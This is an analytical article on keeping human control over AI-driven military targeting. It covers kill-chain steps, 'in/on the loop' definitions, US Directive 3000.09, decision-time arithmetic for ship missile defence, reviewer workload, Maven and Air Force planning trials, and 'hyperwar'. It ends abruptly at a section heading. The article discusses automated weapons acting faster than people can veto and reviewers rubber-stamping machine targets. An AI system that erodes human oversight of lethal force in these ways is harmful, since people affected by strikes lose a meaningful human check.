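# Human control when AI-driven targeting outpaces human decisions

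## What is the difference between deciding each strike and managing the force that strikes?

AI-driven targeting uses artificial intelligence to find, identify and rank military targets and, in some weapons, to attack them. Armed forces want it partly because their sensors collect more than their analysts can look at. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a brief from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, gives this as one of several reasons. They also want it for speed. Software can pick out a vehicle in a video feed and match it with a weapon before an officer has finished reading the report, by which time the vehicle may be gone or firing. As the machines get faster, it becomes harder for a person to judge each attack before it happens.

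Deciding a strike means judging whether to attack a particular target at a particular place and time. Managing a force means setting in advance what it may attack, where and for how long, then watching what it does and stopping it if it goes wrong. Commanders have always managed forces in this sense. A general who ordered a barrage in 1944 approved a firing plan and a target area, and never saw most of what the shells hit. But the observers, gunners and battery officers under the general might notice that the map was wrong or that the village was full of refugees. When machines take over the work of these subordinates, humans make only the higher-level decisions.

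### One target through the kill chain

Soldiers use the term "kill chain" for the steps from first detecting a target to checking whether it was destroyed. The usual steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose the target is a truck-mounted rocket launcher parked under trees some way behind a front line, and the attacking unit flies small drones.

Finding the launcher takes a reconnaissance drone and a person or software to pick out an odd shape under the trees. The small decision at this point is whether the shape is worth a second look. Fixing it means establishing exactly where and what it is, and an intelligence officer decides that it is a launcher and not a timber lorry. A mistake here affects every later step. The unit then tracks the truck. A drone that circles one truck is not searching for others, so a watch officer decides whether to keep the drone on this one.

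The fourth step, confusingly called "target", combines several judgements: whether to attack at all, with which weapon and when, who else is likely to be nearby, and whether the rules of engagement (the orders stating when, where and against whom force may be used) allow it. Staff officers, sometimes with a lawyer, prepare a recommendation and a commander decides. The fifth step, "engage", is carrying out the attack. Afterwards, analysts assess whether it hit the intended target or something else, such as a timber lorry, and decide whether to send a second drone.

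*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, counts three to six people behind one small drone that hits one target in Ukraine, on either side of the war: a pilot for each drone involved, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage. Most of them have no say in whether the target should be hit. The argument over human control is mainly about the commander's decision. Software already does parts of the other jobs, and target recognition and help with navigation are routine in Ukraine.

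The chain has also changed shape. Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) reduce it to sensing, deciding and acting in *Mosaic Warfare*, a study sponsored by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. In its oldest form, one ship or aircraft carried the sensor, the weapon and the crew that decided. Later, one unit could find a target and another could shoot at it. The "kill web" draws on several combinations of sensors and weapons, and in the version that Clark and colleagues favour, commanders and their software can rearrange the combination during an operation. A pilot who found, judged and attacked a target knew at first hand why it was a target, but quite possibly nobody in a web has that first-hand knowledge.

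The kill chain follows the target, while the decision cycle follows whoever is deciding. The American military theorist John Boyd divided the decision cycle into four phases: observe, orient, decide and act. The cycle then repeats, because the act has changed what there is to observe. Orienting, in Boyd's sense, means working out what the enemy is doing and why. Boyd proposed that an army should attack its enemy's orientation to slow the enemy's cycle and eventually collapse it. Theorists thus valued quick decisions well before machines could supply them. People usually mean this cycle when they say "the loop", though the word's meaning has changed. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) uses it very broadly, as a general name for a decision-making process.

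### In, on and out of the loop

A person is *in* the loop if the weapon cannot attack until that person approves the attack. T. X. Hammes, who writes on future warfare, conceded in The Cove, an Australian Army website, that this gives the tightest control in theory, but added that the operator slows the response even when simply accepting the machine's recommendation. A person is *on* the loop if the weapon attacks by itself while the person watches and can veto the attack. A person is *out* of the loop if nobody can intervene, either because there is no radio link or because the attack happens too quickly.

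Weapons of this last sort are older than modern AI. During the Cold War, the US Navy had the Mark 60 CAPTOR, a torpedo in a capsule on the seabed. Its sonar detected passing submarines, its settings excluded surface ships, and it launched without further human input. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a monograph by a US Army strategist at the Army War College, uses the CAPTOR to show how long the American military has trusted such weapons.

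The middle position, on the loop, is the least stable of the three. If a veto takes four seconds to use and an engagement takes three, the person holding the veto can't use it in time and is effectively out of the loop. Leins and Kaspersen, in *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"*, thought that merely being on the loop of an active system would almost certainly leave nobody able to pause, question and stop it.

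The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. Deveraux shows how fine the line is. A weapon that a unit sends to strike an artillery battery at a suspected location counts as semi-autonomous because it is pursuing a selected group, but one sent into enemy territory to hunt for artillery in general counts as autonomous, and the same drone could be used for both missions. There is no internationally agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warned in July 2026 that even people who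 know the American categories routinely conflate them, which can lead to dangerous oversights in the field.

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or plans for a person to approve. In the case of the rocket launcher, it might flag the shape under the trees, identify it and recommend a drone, whereas an autonomous weapon would go on to attack. The formal difference is that a decision-support system always leaves a person in the loop. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that these systems deserve as much urgent attention as autonomous weapons do. A person still formally holds the authority to use force, but short time, limited attention and opaque software can together leave that person with little influence over the decision.

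Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to treat the software that selects targets and directs the drones as a weapon system in its own right, because that is where the lethal decision is made. Their definition still requires that no operator intervenes further, so it would exclude any software whose proposals a person must approve. But they also say the directive would then cover every agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would include decision-support systems. This inconsistency matters in practice because President Trump's administration ordered an update of the directive in June 2026.

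All these labels assume that we know which loop is meant. Joseph Chapa, an Air Force officer who was that service's first chief responsible AI ethics officer, objected to this way of speaking in the magazine Providence. His example was the AMRAAM, a medium-range air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. A fighter pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and fires the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and computes the best path to hit it. The same missile has a human in the loop if the loop includes the pilot's decision to fire, but not if the loop is only the choice of path. Chapa also points out that, contrary to a common reassurance, the Pentagon has never had a general policy of keeping a human in the loop. It has made that promise for nuclear weapons, but for other weapons it requires "appropriate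 levels of human judgment", which leaves a good deal of room for interpretation.

Deveraux builds on Chapa's complaint that speakers fail to say which loop they mean. Deveraux argues that a human is always in the loop, because people design the weapon, give it a mission and choose when and where to use it, and that the Pentagon should redefine the loop to include all of that. This definition is too broad. If the loop includes a weapon's design, then every weapon has a person in the loop, a landmine as much as a rifle, and the phrase no longer distinguishes a weapon that people govern well from one they have stopped controlling. It seems better to keep the loop small and give the larger arrangement its own name.

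### The management chain

That larger arrangement is the management chain, the people above the level of the individual strike who authorise a system, set its limits, supervise its results and can suspend it. The phrase is descriptive, not an established term. An officer would more likely say "chain of command", but that leaves out the officials who approve a weapon and the engineers who configure its software, who make some of the most important decisions. People in the management chain work on very different timescales.

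| Who | What they decide | Rough timescale |
|---|---|---|
| Political leaders | Whether to fight, against whom, and within what general limits | Weeks to years |
| Officials who approve weapons | Whether a system may enter development, and later whether forces may have it | Years |
| Engineers and testers | Which objects it can recognise, which modes it has, what it does when it loses contact | Months to years, less for a software update |
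| Senior commanders | Rules of engagement, areas of operation, who may release which weapon | Days to months |
| Unit commanders and their staffs | Whether to use it on this mission, against which types of target, where and for how long | Hours to days |
| Supervisors on watch | When to switch it on, change its mode or halt it | Seconds to hours |

In the United States, Directive 3000.09 requires most autonomous weapons to pass two senior reviews. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development begins. Before it is fielded, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. A later version that differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, surroundings or intended targets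 must pass both reviews again.

Lower in the chain of command, the question is who may release the weapon. Deveraux, who wants the Pentagon to write rules for certification, authority, restrictions and accountability, warns against keeping release authority with the secretary or a theatre commander. He would give it to a division or joint task force for the most controversial systems, those that operate deep in enemy territory, and to a brigade or even a battalion for the rest. This would put the decision with someone who knows the local situation, but it would also give many more people the power to start a conflict, a drawback Deveraux discusses only briefly.

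Each level depends on the work done at the levels above it and cannot easily correct that work. If the software cannot tell a tank from a tractor, a colonel's orders on the morning of the attack will not fix the problem; the colonel can only keep the system away from farms. A writer for the Modern War Institute at West Point concludes that commanders need to be able to limit what an autonomous system may do, against which targets and with what human involvement, or they will not dare to field it.

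The American chain of command is still being developed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for working out its details (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The new command would add a link to the chain, and someone would have to decide how to divide authority between it and the existing commanders.

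Military doctrine has long distinguished command from control, which is close to the distinction between managing and deciding. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Australian definitions. Command includes responsibility, authority and accountability, as well as making decisions and leading. Control is narrower, covering authority over part of what subordinate organisations do, and concerns carrying out orders. Western armies mostly profess mission command, which has roots in nineteenth-century Prussia. Under it, the commander states the purpose, the constraints and the intended result, and the subordinate works out how to achieve it.

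Hepworth and colleagues would extend this to machines. The usual standard in the debate is "meaningful human control", a contested phrase which roughly means that people must have enough information, time and power to govern the use of force. They think this standard assumes fairly simple machines and a human who micromanages them, and they propose "meaningful human command" instead. They partly concede a weakness in the analogy. When they ask whether a machine can satisfy the principles of mission command, they answer "Yes and No" for several of them, including trust and initiative. A lieutenant ordered to hold a bridge will see that the order has lost its purpose once the river freezes over, but a machine would detect this only if somebody had anticipated ice.

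Clark and colleagues had already proposed "human command and machine control". A commander tells the control system which tasks to accomplish, estimates the enemy's size and effectiveness, and chooses which forces the system may draw on. The system queries those forces about what each can contribute (they compare this to a ride-sharing app looking for a car), simulates combinations and proposes one or more plans. The commander picks a plan, or changes the task and runs the system again, which uses up some of the time the machine was meant to save. Human staff would send out the orders at first, and the system would do so later. The commander and staff have to review the plans, which limits how many tasks one commander can run.

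They also draw a useful boundary, saying that machine control would turn into something else if the system determined the tasks, wrote its own orders and approved its own plan. But they describe a design for a future force, and they name the commander's trust in unfamiliar plans as a key difficulty.

The word "control" is therefore easy to misread. In "machine control" it means matching units to tasks, while in "meaningful human control" it means the power to govern the use of force at all. One can consistently believe that machines should have the first kind of control and people should keep the second.

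### A ship's missile defence on automatic

Aegis, the combat system that US Navy ships have carried for decades, links radar, computers and weapons to handle an engagement from detection to kill. Its crew can choose among modes that leave more or less of the engagement to the machine. They can also load it in advance with sets of instructions, which the Navy calls doctrines, that express the commander's intent. Deveraux points out that a crew may have only seconds between detecting an incoming missile and having to hit it, often too few for a human to respond. Hammes notes that the Navy recognised this problem decades ago.

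Suppose a destroyer is escorting tankers through a strait, and its captain learns that missile batteries on the shore have switched on their radars. The captain sets the ship's defences to fire automatically at low, fast objects on the side facing the coast, and leaves them on manual elsewhere because airliners cross there. (An American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, though in that case the captain made the decision.) Some minutes later two missiles come over the horizon. The radar detects them, the computer matches them with the captain's criteria and the launcher fires. An officer at the console can override the system, but the interceptors are in the air before the officer has made sense of the screen.

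No person observed, oriented, decided or acted for those two missiles, so the officer who was nominally on the loop was in practice outside the decision cycle. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke, whom Deveraux cites, use the minotaur, with its animal's head on a human body, to describe arrangements like this, in which people have a lot to do before they activate the system and very little afterwards.

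Yet people made many decisions that shaped the engagement, all of them outside the individual strikes. A fleet commander sent the ship into the strait and issued its rules of engagement. The captain chose the sector, the criteria and the moment, and can undo each of those choices when the batteries stop firing. Years earlier, engineers decided which radar contacts would count as low and fast, and they can revise that definition if an interceptor goes after the wrong object. One human check is absent by design, because Directive 3000.09 exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship against sudden or massed attack from the two senior reviews, as long as they target objects, not people.

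The ship is an easy case because its weapons fire at missiles, the danger passes quickly, and the captain is on board and soon finds out what the interceptors hit. One of Deveraux's scenarios is a force of armed drones that circles above an enemy supply road, with settings that might permit an attack on any group of three or more vehicles. If communications fail, the drones carry on and may strike without anyone on their own side knowing. The officer who activated them has the same place in the management chain as the destroyer's captain, but may have to wait for a reconnaissance flight to learn what was in the vehicles they hit.

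## Why does AI leave so little time for a human decision?

When people say that machines have outpaced human decisions, they may mean latency, the time that one decision takes from start to finish, or throughput, the number of decisions that an organisation completes in a given time. Latency is the problem when a destroyer in a strait has to fire within seconds, because no officer can make sense of a new radar contact that quickly. A headquarters that receives forty proposed targets an hour has a throughput problem. It may have all day to strike any one of them but too few people to look at each one properly.

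More staff can fix a shortage of throughput but can do little about latency. Three more reviewers would help the headquarters clear its backlog sooner, but extra officers at the destroyer's console would mostly get in one another's way. AI also plays a different part in each problem. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that countries have had automatic defences against missiles since at least the 1980s, long before the current wave of AI. The large volume of proposed targets is newer, and much of it comes from AI.

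### The missile over the horizon

Radar waves travel almost in a straight line while the Earth's surface curves away beneath them, so a missile that skims the sea stays out of sight until it comes over the horizon. A standard approximation, which allows for the slight bending of radar waves in the atmosphere, puts the distance to the horizon in kilometres at 4.12 times the square root of the height in metres. With an antenna 20 metres above the water and a missile flying at 5 metres, the ship can first detect the missile at

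4.12 × (√20 + √5) ≈ 28 kilometres.

A missile that flies at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers this distance in about 90 seconds. At 850 metres per second, two and a half times the speed of sound, it takes about 32 seconds.

The crew has only part of that time to decide. Suppose that the radar and computer need five seconds to confirm the contact, that the ship's interceptor averages one kilometre per second, and that the captain wants to stop the missile at least five kilometres away. The fast missile reaches that point about 27 seconds after it appears. The ship has to launch the interceptor five seconds before that, leaving a person about 17 seconds to decide after the contact is confirmed. A prudent captain will also want time for a second shot if the first one misses. If the crew needs three seconds to see the result of the first shot, the first interceptor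 has to meet the missile about 12 kilometres out. The ship then has to launch it about seven seconds after the missile appears, which leaves about two seconds for the decision.

| Missile speed | Horizon to ship | Left for a person, one shot | Left for a person, with time for a second shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | about 90 s | about 65 s | about 55 s |
| 850 m/s | about 32 s | about 17 s | about 2 s |

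The assumptions are round numbers and don't describe any particular ship. The fast missile flies not quite three times as fast as the slow one, but it cuts the time for human thought from most of a minute to almost nothing, because the radar and the interceptor need nearly all of the shorter flight time.

Navies can gain some warning time by placing radar higher. Doubling the height of the antenna gives the crew about nine more seconds against the fast missile. An aircraft carrying a radar at 3,000 metres could in principle detect the missile 235 kilometres away, giving over four and a half minutes of warning, provided that the radar can pick out so small an object against the waves. A ship without such an aircraft is limited to its own radar horizon, so warning time depends partly on what a navy has bought and where its aircraft are.

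Armies also have to make decisions quickly. When an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003, the battery's operator had less than ten seconds to decide, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to limit autonomous weapons.

### How long people need

Studies of drivers in partly automated cars provide some of the best measurements of how quickly people can take in a scene. Researchers have spent years timing how these drivers, who may be reading, respond when the car suddenly hands back control.

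Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane motorway from the driver's viewpoint. The clips lasted between 1 and 20 seconds and contained four or six other cars. After each clip, the participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was slower than their own car, faster, or the same speed. Longer clips helped people count the cars more accurately up to about 7 seconds, and place them more accurately up to about 12. Their judgement of relative speed was still improving at 20 seconds. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because people have to find the cars before they can track them.

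A military console displays speeds as numbers, so its operator would avoid some of this. But the experiment also involved far less than a targeting decision. Psychologists commonly divide awareness of a situation into perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly tested perception. Participants didn't have to say which car was dangerous or do anything about it, and they knew that a clip was coming. Seven to twelve seconds is therefore better read as the time needed to see what is there than the time needed to judge it.

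A minor result of the study was that participants' sense of whether they had had enough time was not significantly related to how accurately they placed the cars. An officer supervising a machine may therefore feel that they understand the situation when they don't.

People can act much sooner than they can understand what is happening. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how drivers take back control from automated cars. It measures the time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually defined as turning the steering wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake beyond a tenth of its travel. An earlier analysis of 520 cases, cited in the review, found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Most studies find that some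 drivers take much longer than the rest, so a system designed around the average will give some drivers too little time. Drivers respond faster in emergencies and more slowly in traffic. In one experiment listed in the review, young drivers with no other task took 2.6 seconds on a quiet road and 3.5 seconds on a crowded one.

Pressing a veto button is an input of this kind. A person can do it within about three seconds of an alarm, but needs longer to act safely or understand the situation. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* brings together several experiments on how much warning a driver should get. Drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning, acted most safely with seven, and were most aware of the situation with 16 to 30. Simulator studies cited by Lu and colleagues found that drivers needed at least eight seconds' warning to detect a hidden pedestrian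 hazard as accurately as when they had been driving themselves, and that they may need up to 40 seconds to regain fully steady control of the car.

Experts can judge typical cases very quickly. Lu and colleagues cite a 1988 study in which radiologists looked at X-rays for a quarter of a second. They caught 70 per cent of the obvious cancers and 30 per cent of the subtle ones, compared with 98 and 74 per cent when they had unlimited time. An experienced intelligence officer would probably show a similar pattern, recognising a rocket launcher at a glance but needing longer to identify a timber lorry that resembles one. Rushing reduces accuracy most on the difficult cases, which are the ones a human check is meant to catch.

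Liang and colleagues find that results improve as the car allows more time than the driver is likely to need, but worsen if it allows far too much. Some drivers treat a very early request to take over as a false alarm. Warnings on real roads can also come far too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two cars alerted the driver only about half a second before leaving their lane. That is about a fifth of the average reaction time, too short for the warning to help the drivers, who were nominally supervising the cars.

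It is uncertain how well the driving figures apply to weapons. A trained crew that expects an attack should react faster than a motorist who has been watching a film. But the crew also faces an enemy who tries to deceive it, and it may kill people by firing or by waiting. If the driving figures are even roughly right for a crew, the captain has time to understand the situation and think a little when the missile is slow. When it is fast, the captain has time to understand the situation only by giving up the second shot. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the law to require at least five seconds for a human decision, which is longer than it takes to react but shorter than it takes to understand the situation.

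### A thousand targets a day

The number of reviewers busy at any moment equals the rate at which targets arrive multiplied by the time each review takes. At 1,000 targets in 24 hours, roughly the pace reported from the opening of the 2026 war against Iran, one target arrives every 86 seconds.

| Time spent on each target | Reviewers busy at any moment | People needed for three eight-hour shifts |
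|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.23 | 3 |
| 10 minutes | 7 | 21 |
| 2 hours | 83 | 250 |

One person can thus give a thousand targets 20 seconds each in about a quarter of a day. Ten minutes each would take a small office. Two hours each would take 250 reviewers, and a country that can afford a thousand precision weapons a day can afford to pay them. A force that gives each target only 20 seconds does so because of its decisions about staff and pace, whereas physics limits the time available to the destroyer.

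The averages somewhat understate how many reviewers are needed. Targets arrive in bunches and some take longer to review than others, so a team with exactly enough people for the average will fall further and further behind. The standard queueing formula assumes random arrivals and reviews of varying length. If reviews average ten minutes and the pace never lets up, it gives an average wait that eventually reaches nearly three hours with seven reviewers but is under a minute with ten. Peaks require still more people. If a third of the day's targets arrive within two hours, about 28 reviewers will be busy.

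Armies have always had more decisions to make than one person could handle, so they built hierarchies. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that squads, platoons, companies and battalions exist mainly because of the limits of human cognition, since no commander could give direct orders to 10,000 soldiers. Having several people review targets in parallel likewise divides up decisions that one person couldn't handle alone.

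Adding reviewers only helps up to a point. If every approved target still goes to one commander for 30 seconds, a thousand targets will take up more than eight hours of that commander's day. Twenty reviewers working separately may each approve a reasonable strike without noticing that together they have cut every road to a hospital. Reviewers also need to be skilled. A force can hire clerks quickly, but it takes years to train an analyst who knows what a normal week looks like in a particular town.

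When AI proposes targets faster than people can review them, the proposals wait in a queue, and that wait can also use up the time available for a decision. A proposal to bomb a bridge can wait because the bridge will still be there tomorrow. But a rocket launcher may drive off in ten minutes, and if the review starts after eight, only two are left. Reviewing mobile targets first helps as long as most targets are fixed.

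The hurry to strike the bridge therefore comes from the campaign plan. A commander with seven reviewers who insists on ten minutes per target can strike about a thousand targets a day at most. To strike five thousand, the commander would need 28 more reviewers or would have to cut each review to two minutes. Striking more slowly gives the enemy time to disperse, hide and repair, but somebody in the management chain can weigh that military disadvantage against the mistakes that hurried reviewers will make.

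### The steps that AI shortens

The best public account of how AI changes targeting comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which has used a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon to develop a decision-support tool, the Maven Smart System. For *Building the Tech Coalition*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Probasco (2024) interviewed people involved in the project. Without Maven, the staff who coordinate artillery and air strikes work largely by hand to collect and process data, ask for permission, match a weapon to the target and pass on the approval. They also have no easy access to satellite images.

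Maven brings the images in and marks the parts an analyst should look at, which speeds up finding and fixing targets. It then passes the case from the analyst to the officer who chooses targets, to the firing unit, and back to the analysts who assess the damage. Much of the time saved therefore comes from ordinary office automation. For example, transferring coordinates automatically between systems saves an officer minutes of copying and requires no machine judgment. In 2024 an officer told C4ISRNET, a defence news site, that handing over a target now took less than a minute.

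The corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many consider the most efficient in American history. Army leaders hoped to go further and make a thousand good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. At that rate, 20 people who did nothing but decide would each have 72 seconds per decision, or 18 seconds if only five of them had the authority to decide.

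Probasco left out details of how Maven performs because American forces were using it in operations. Her comparison is therefore about efficiency, which the general in charge also used to judge the project's progress. It does not show whether the 20 people make as few mistakes as the 2,000 did. The exercises have continued, and in Scarlet Dragon 26-1, according to the U.S. Department of War, troops practised loading a mobile rocket launcher onto a transport aircraft and deploying it rapidly while it received targeting data through Maven.

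The US Air Force has tested software for a later step, planning how to attack a target once someone has chosen it, including which aircraft should carry which weapon, along which route and with what support. In 2025 it ran three experiments, called DASH, in which software companies and an Air Force team built planning tools and officers tested them. In the first, the tools made planning about seven times faster. In the second, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds, a rate some 400 times higher.

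Some of the software's plans would not have worked, and Major General Robert Claude described the errors as subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives an example in which the software proposed infrared-guided weapons without properly accounting for the weather. Claude blamed the errors on the developers having been given only two weeks. He expected later tools to do better, but thought that for the foreseeable future a person would have to check the plans.

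That check uses up most of the time saved. If an officer spends one minute on each of the ten plans, planning takes ten minutes instead of 16, and the 400-fold advantage shrinks to less than twofold. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Checking one vendor's solutions at a minute each would take an officer more than 100 hours. In practice the officer would look only at the few that the software ranked highest, so the ranking would largely determine the officer's choice.

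The Air Force's figures for the third experiment also cast doubt on the officer's ability to plan. Henley's report for the service, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, says that people took around 19 minutes and that only 48 per cent of their plans were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable. If these results hold outside the laboratory, an officer who replaces the machine's plan with their own will usually make things worse. However, the comparison is between the best of several tools and typical human performance. It also largely leaves out the weather, which had caused problems for the software shortly before. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers announced closed airfields and delays by hand. Even if people are poor at drawing up such plans, they may still be the only ones to notice bad weather.

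Faster software makes the human step look slow even if the person takes no longer than before. Suppose that planning takes 16 minutes and a commander's approval takes two, a ninth of the total. If software cuts the planning to eight seconds, the same two minutes make up 94 per cent of the total. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security website, describes this as a ceiling, because AI can shorten observing and orienting to almost nothing, but the cycle runs at human speed as long as a person decides.

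The weapon's flight time also affects how much difference removing the commander makes. If the commander takes two minutes to decide and the missile needs ten to reach the target, removing the commander saves two minutes out of twelve. That may matter if the launcher is about to move, but it is a modest gain for giving up the last human judgement. Scharre similarly argued in a 2016 study, quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation, that a person who only has to authorise the target while the weapon steers itself need not cause much delay. The argument for removing the person is strongest where the human decision takes up most of the remaining time, as it does on the destroyer.

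### Why armed forces accept the pace

Robert Work, deputy secretary of defence under President Obama and for a time under President Trump, made the competitive argument by asking how the United States would respond if its rivals adopted "Terminators" that decided faster, "even if they're bad", while American machines were still helping humans. By the time of Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021), the idea had become a general forecast that success in battle would increasingly depend on making decisions faster with the help of algorithms.

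A quick bad decision is better than a slow good one if the first shot decides the fight and a wrong shot does little harm. Missile defence comes close to meeting these conditions, since an interceptor fired at a flock of birds wastes only money. In a bombing campaign, the faster side may use up its weapons on empty sheds and kill civilians, and its enemy will still be able to fight.

Scharre, who quotes Work's question in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), rejects the popular phrase "arms race" because spending on military AI was far too low to fit the usual definition. He calls the situation a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. One side automates to react faster, and the other follows to keep up. Each step is rational for the state that takes it, but neither side gains an advantage and both end up with less control over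 their forces. Scharre compares this to the evolution of predators and prey, which both get faster without either getting ahead.

Suspicion alone can drive this kind of dilemma, because a state that waits for proof of its rival's speed may get it too late. There is little public evidence about who is ahead. The Cipher Brief's contributor asserts that America's adversaries are moving towards machine speed faster than the United States, but his figures come from computer security. The average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first known exploitation fell from about a year in 2021 to less than a day in 2026. A cyber defender who waits for a person to approve each repair may lose. The figures do not show whether Chinese or Russian commanders have stopped waiting for people to approve lethal strikes, and the contributor concedes that the case for autonomy is harder to make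 for such strikes.

Jamming gives armed forces a reason to use autonomous weapons that has little to do with speed. When an enemy jams the radio link, the drone's operator cannot approve an attack, however long the drone waits. The drone can turn back, crash, or complete the attack on its own. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is generally sceptical of autonomous weapons, calls this the strongest operational case for them. It adds that losing the link also makes it impossible to recall the weapon, which is an argument against autonomy. A more robust link would address jamming, and so would a drone that attacks only what its operator selected before the link failed, but better software for the commander would not.

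Testers and officials who never approve a strike also face time pressure. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has called for the Pentagon to adopt AI at "wartime speed", which refers to buying and fielding the technology, not to the pace of strikes. Such haste gives testers and officials less time to do their work, and Scharre gives an older example of the result. Under schedule pressure, the programme for the V-22 Osprey, a tilt-rotor aircraft, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused a crash that killed 19 people. If officers can no longer judge each strike, they depend more heavily on testing done beforehand.

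"Hyperwar" and the "battlefield singularity" describe where the competition might end. John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, the founder of an AI company, popularised "hyperwar" in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute (2017). They meant a conflict in which humans make almost none of the decisions, so the decision cycle takes almost no time. They stressed both the speed of automated decisions (latency) and the number of actions machines can carry out at once (throughput), without separating the two. The "battlefield singularity" is the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions. Scharre, who attributes the idea to Chinese military academics, discussed it in CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) and warned that ceding control could be catastrophic.

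The American Security Project's *Hyperwar* predicts that in hyperwar, machines will take over tactical decisions while humans keep strategic ones. This is close to the distinction between deciding strikes and managing a force, but it assumes that people can tell in advance which decisions are tactical and which are strategic. A tactical decision can have strategic consequences, for example when a drone destroys a single radar on the wrong side of a border.

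### Doubts about speed

Scharre does not expect the singularity soon. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in October 2025, he thought the shift might take several decades. Armed forces tend to be conservative about such changes and seldom know what works until they fight. He pictures the small zone of automatic combat around a warship growing until it covers a whole front, with thousands of drones on each side and humans giving general directions like coaches on the touchline. He also thinks human judgement will remain valuable, though he has no good answer to how anyone could limit the speed of war.

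"Several decades" refers to that whole front, but individual steps have sped up much sooner. In Schneider's 2022 interview *AI and the Future of War*, Scharre expected AI to cut perhaps several hours from the targeting cycle over about the next six years. Two years later, the Army was handing over targets in under a minute. A war could therefore put great pressure on its human reviewers long before it became a hyperwar.

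Other critics doubt that machines can replace human judgement in war. A paper from Brookings (2020) argued that machines can replace people where a problem is well defined and data are plentiful, which is rare in war. It concluded that AI would make human judgement more necessary, and that even junior personnel would need to understand local conditions and politics. The DASH results count against part of this argument, because planning an air attack was well defined enough for software to do it better than people. But the planners in Las Vegas were given their targets. They did not have to decide whether the launcher was worth attacking or consider what people in the village next to it would do afterwards.

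Johnson (2022) bases a related objection on Boyd's decision cycle. Boyd emphasized orientation, which Johnson argues depends on human perception, emotion and rules of thumb, particularly in new and confusing situations. On this view, a force that speeds up everything except orientation will act on its misunderstandings more quickly. But people also misunderstand their enemies, and Johnson's argument alone cannot show that they do so less often than a machine would.

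A higher rate of strikes does not necessarily bring victory closer. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, recalls the "body count" of the Vietnam War, when Robert McNamara's Pentagon measured progress by the number of enemy dead. Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, accepts that AI can speed up operations and reduce commanders' work, but he warns against trusting numbers in war, where much of what matters cannot be counted. One such number is targets struck per day, which is easy to report and goes up whenever reviewers spend less time on each target.

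## What do people actually do when they approve machine-selected targets at speed?

An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds may not have checked it, or may be confirming what several colleagues have already checked, and the time alone is not enough to tell which. A check is useful if the officer could notice a mistake and would then act on it.

Human review of a machine-selected target can fail because the reviewer has too little time or lacks the information that would expose a mistake. Reviewers may also trust the machine too much and approve a target despite having the time and information to reject it. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. These failures reinforce one another, since a hurried reviewer has more reason to rely on the machine, but they need different remedies. For example, extra staff will give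 reviewers more time, but that won't help if their screens don't show that a building has become a school.

### The Tornado over Kuwait

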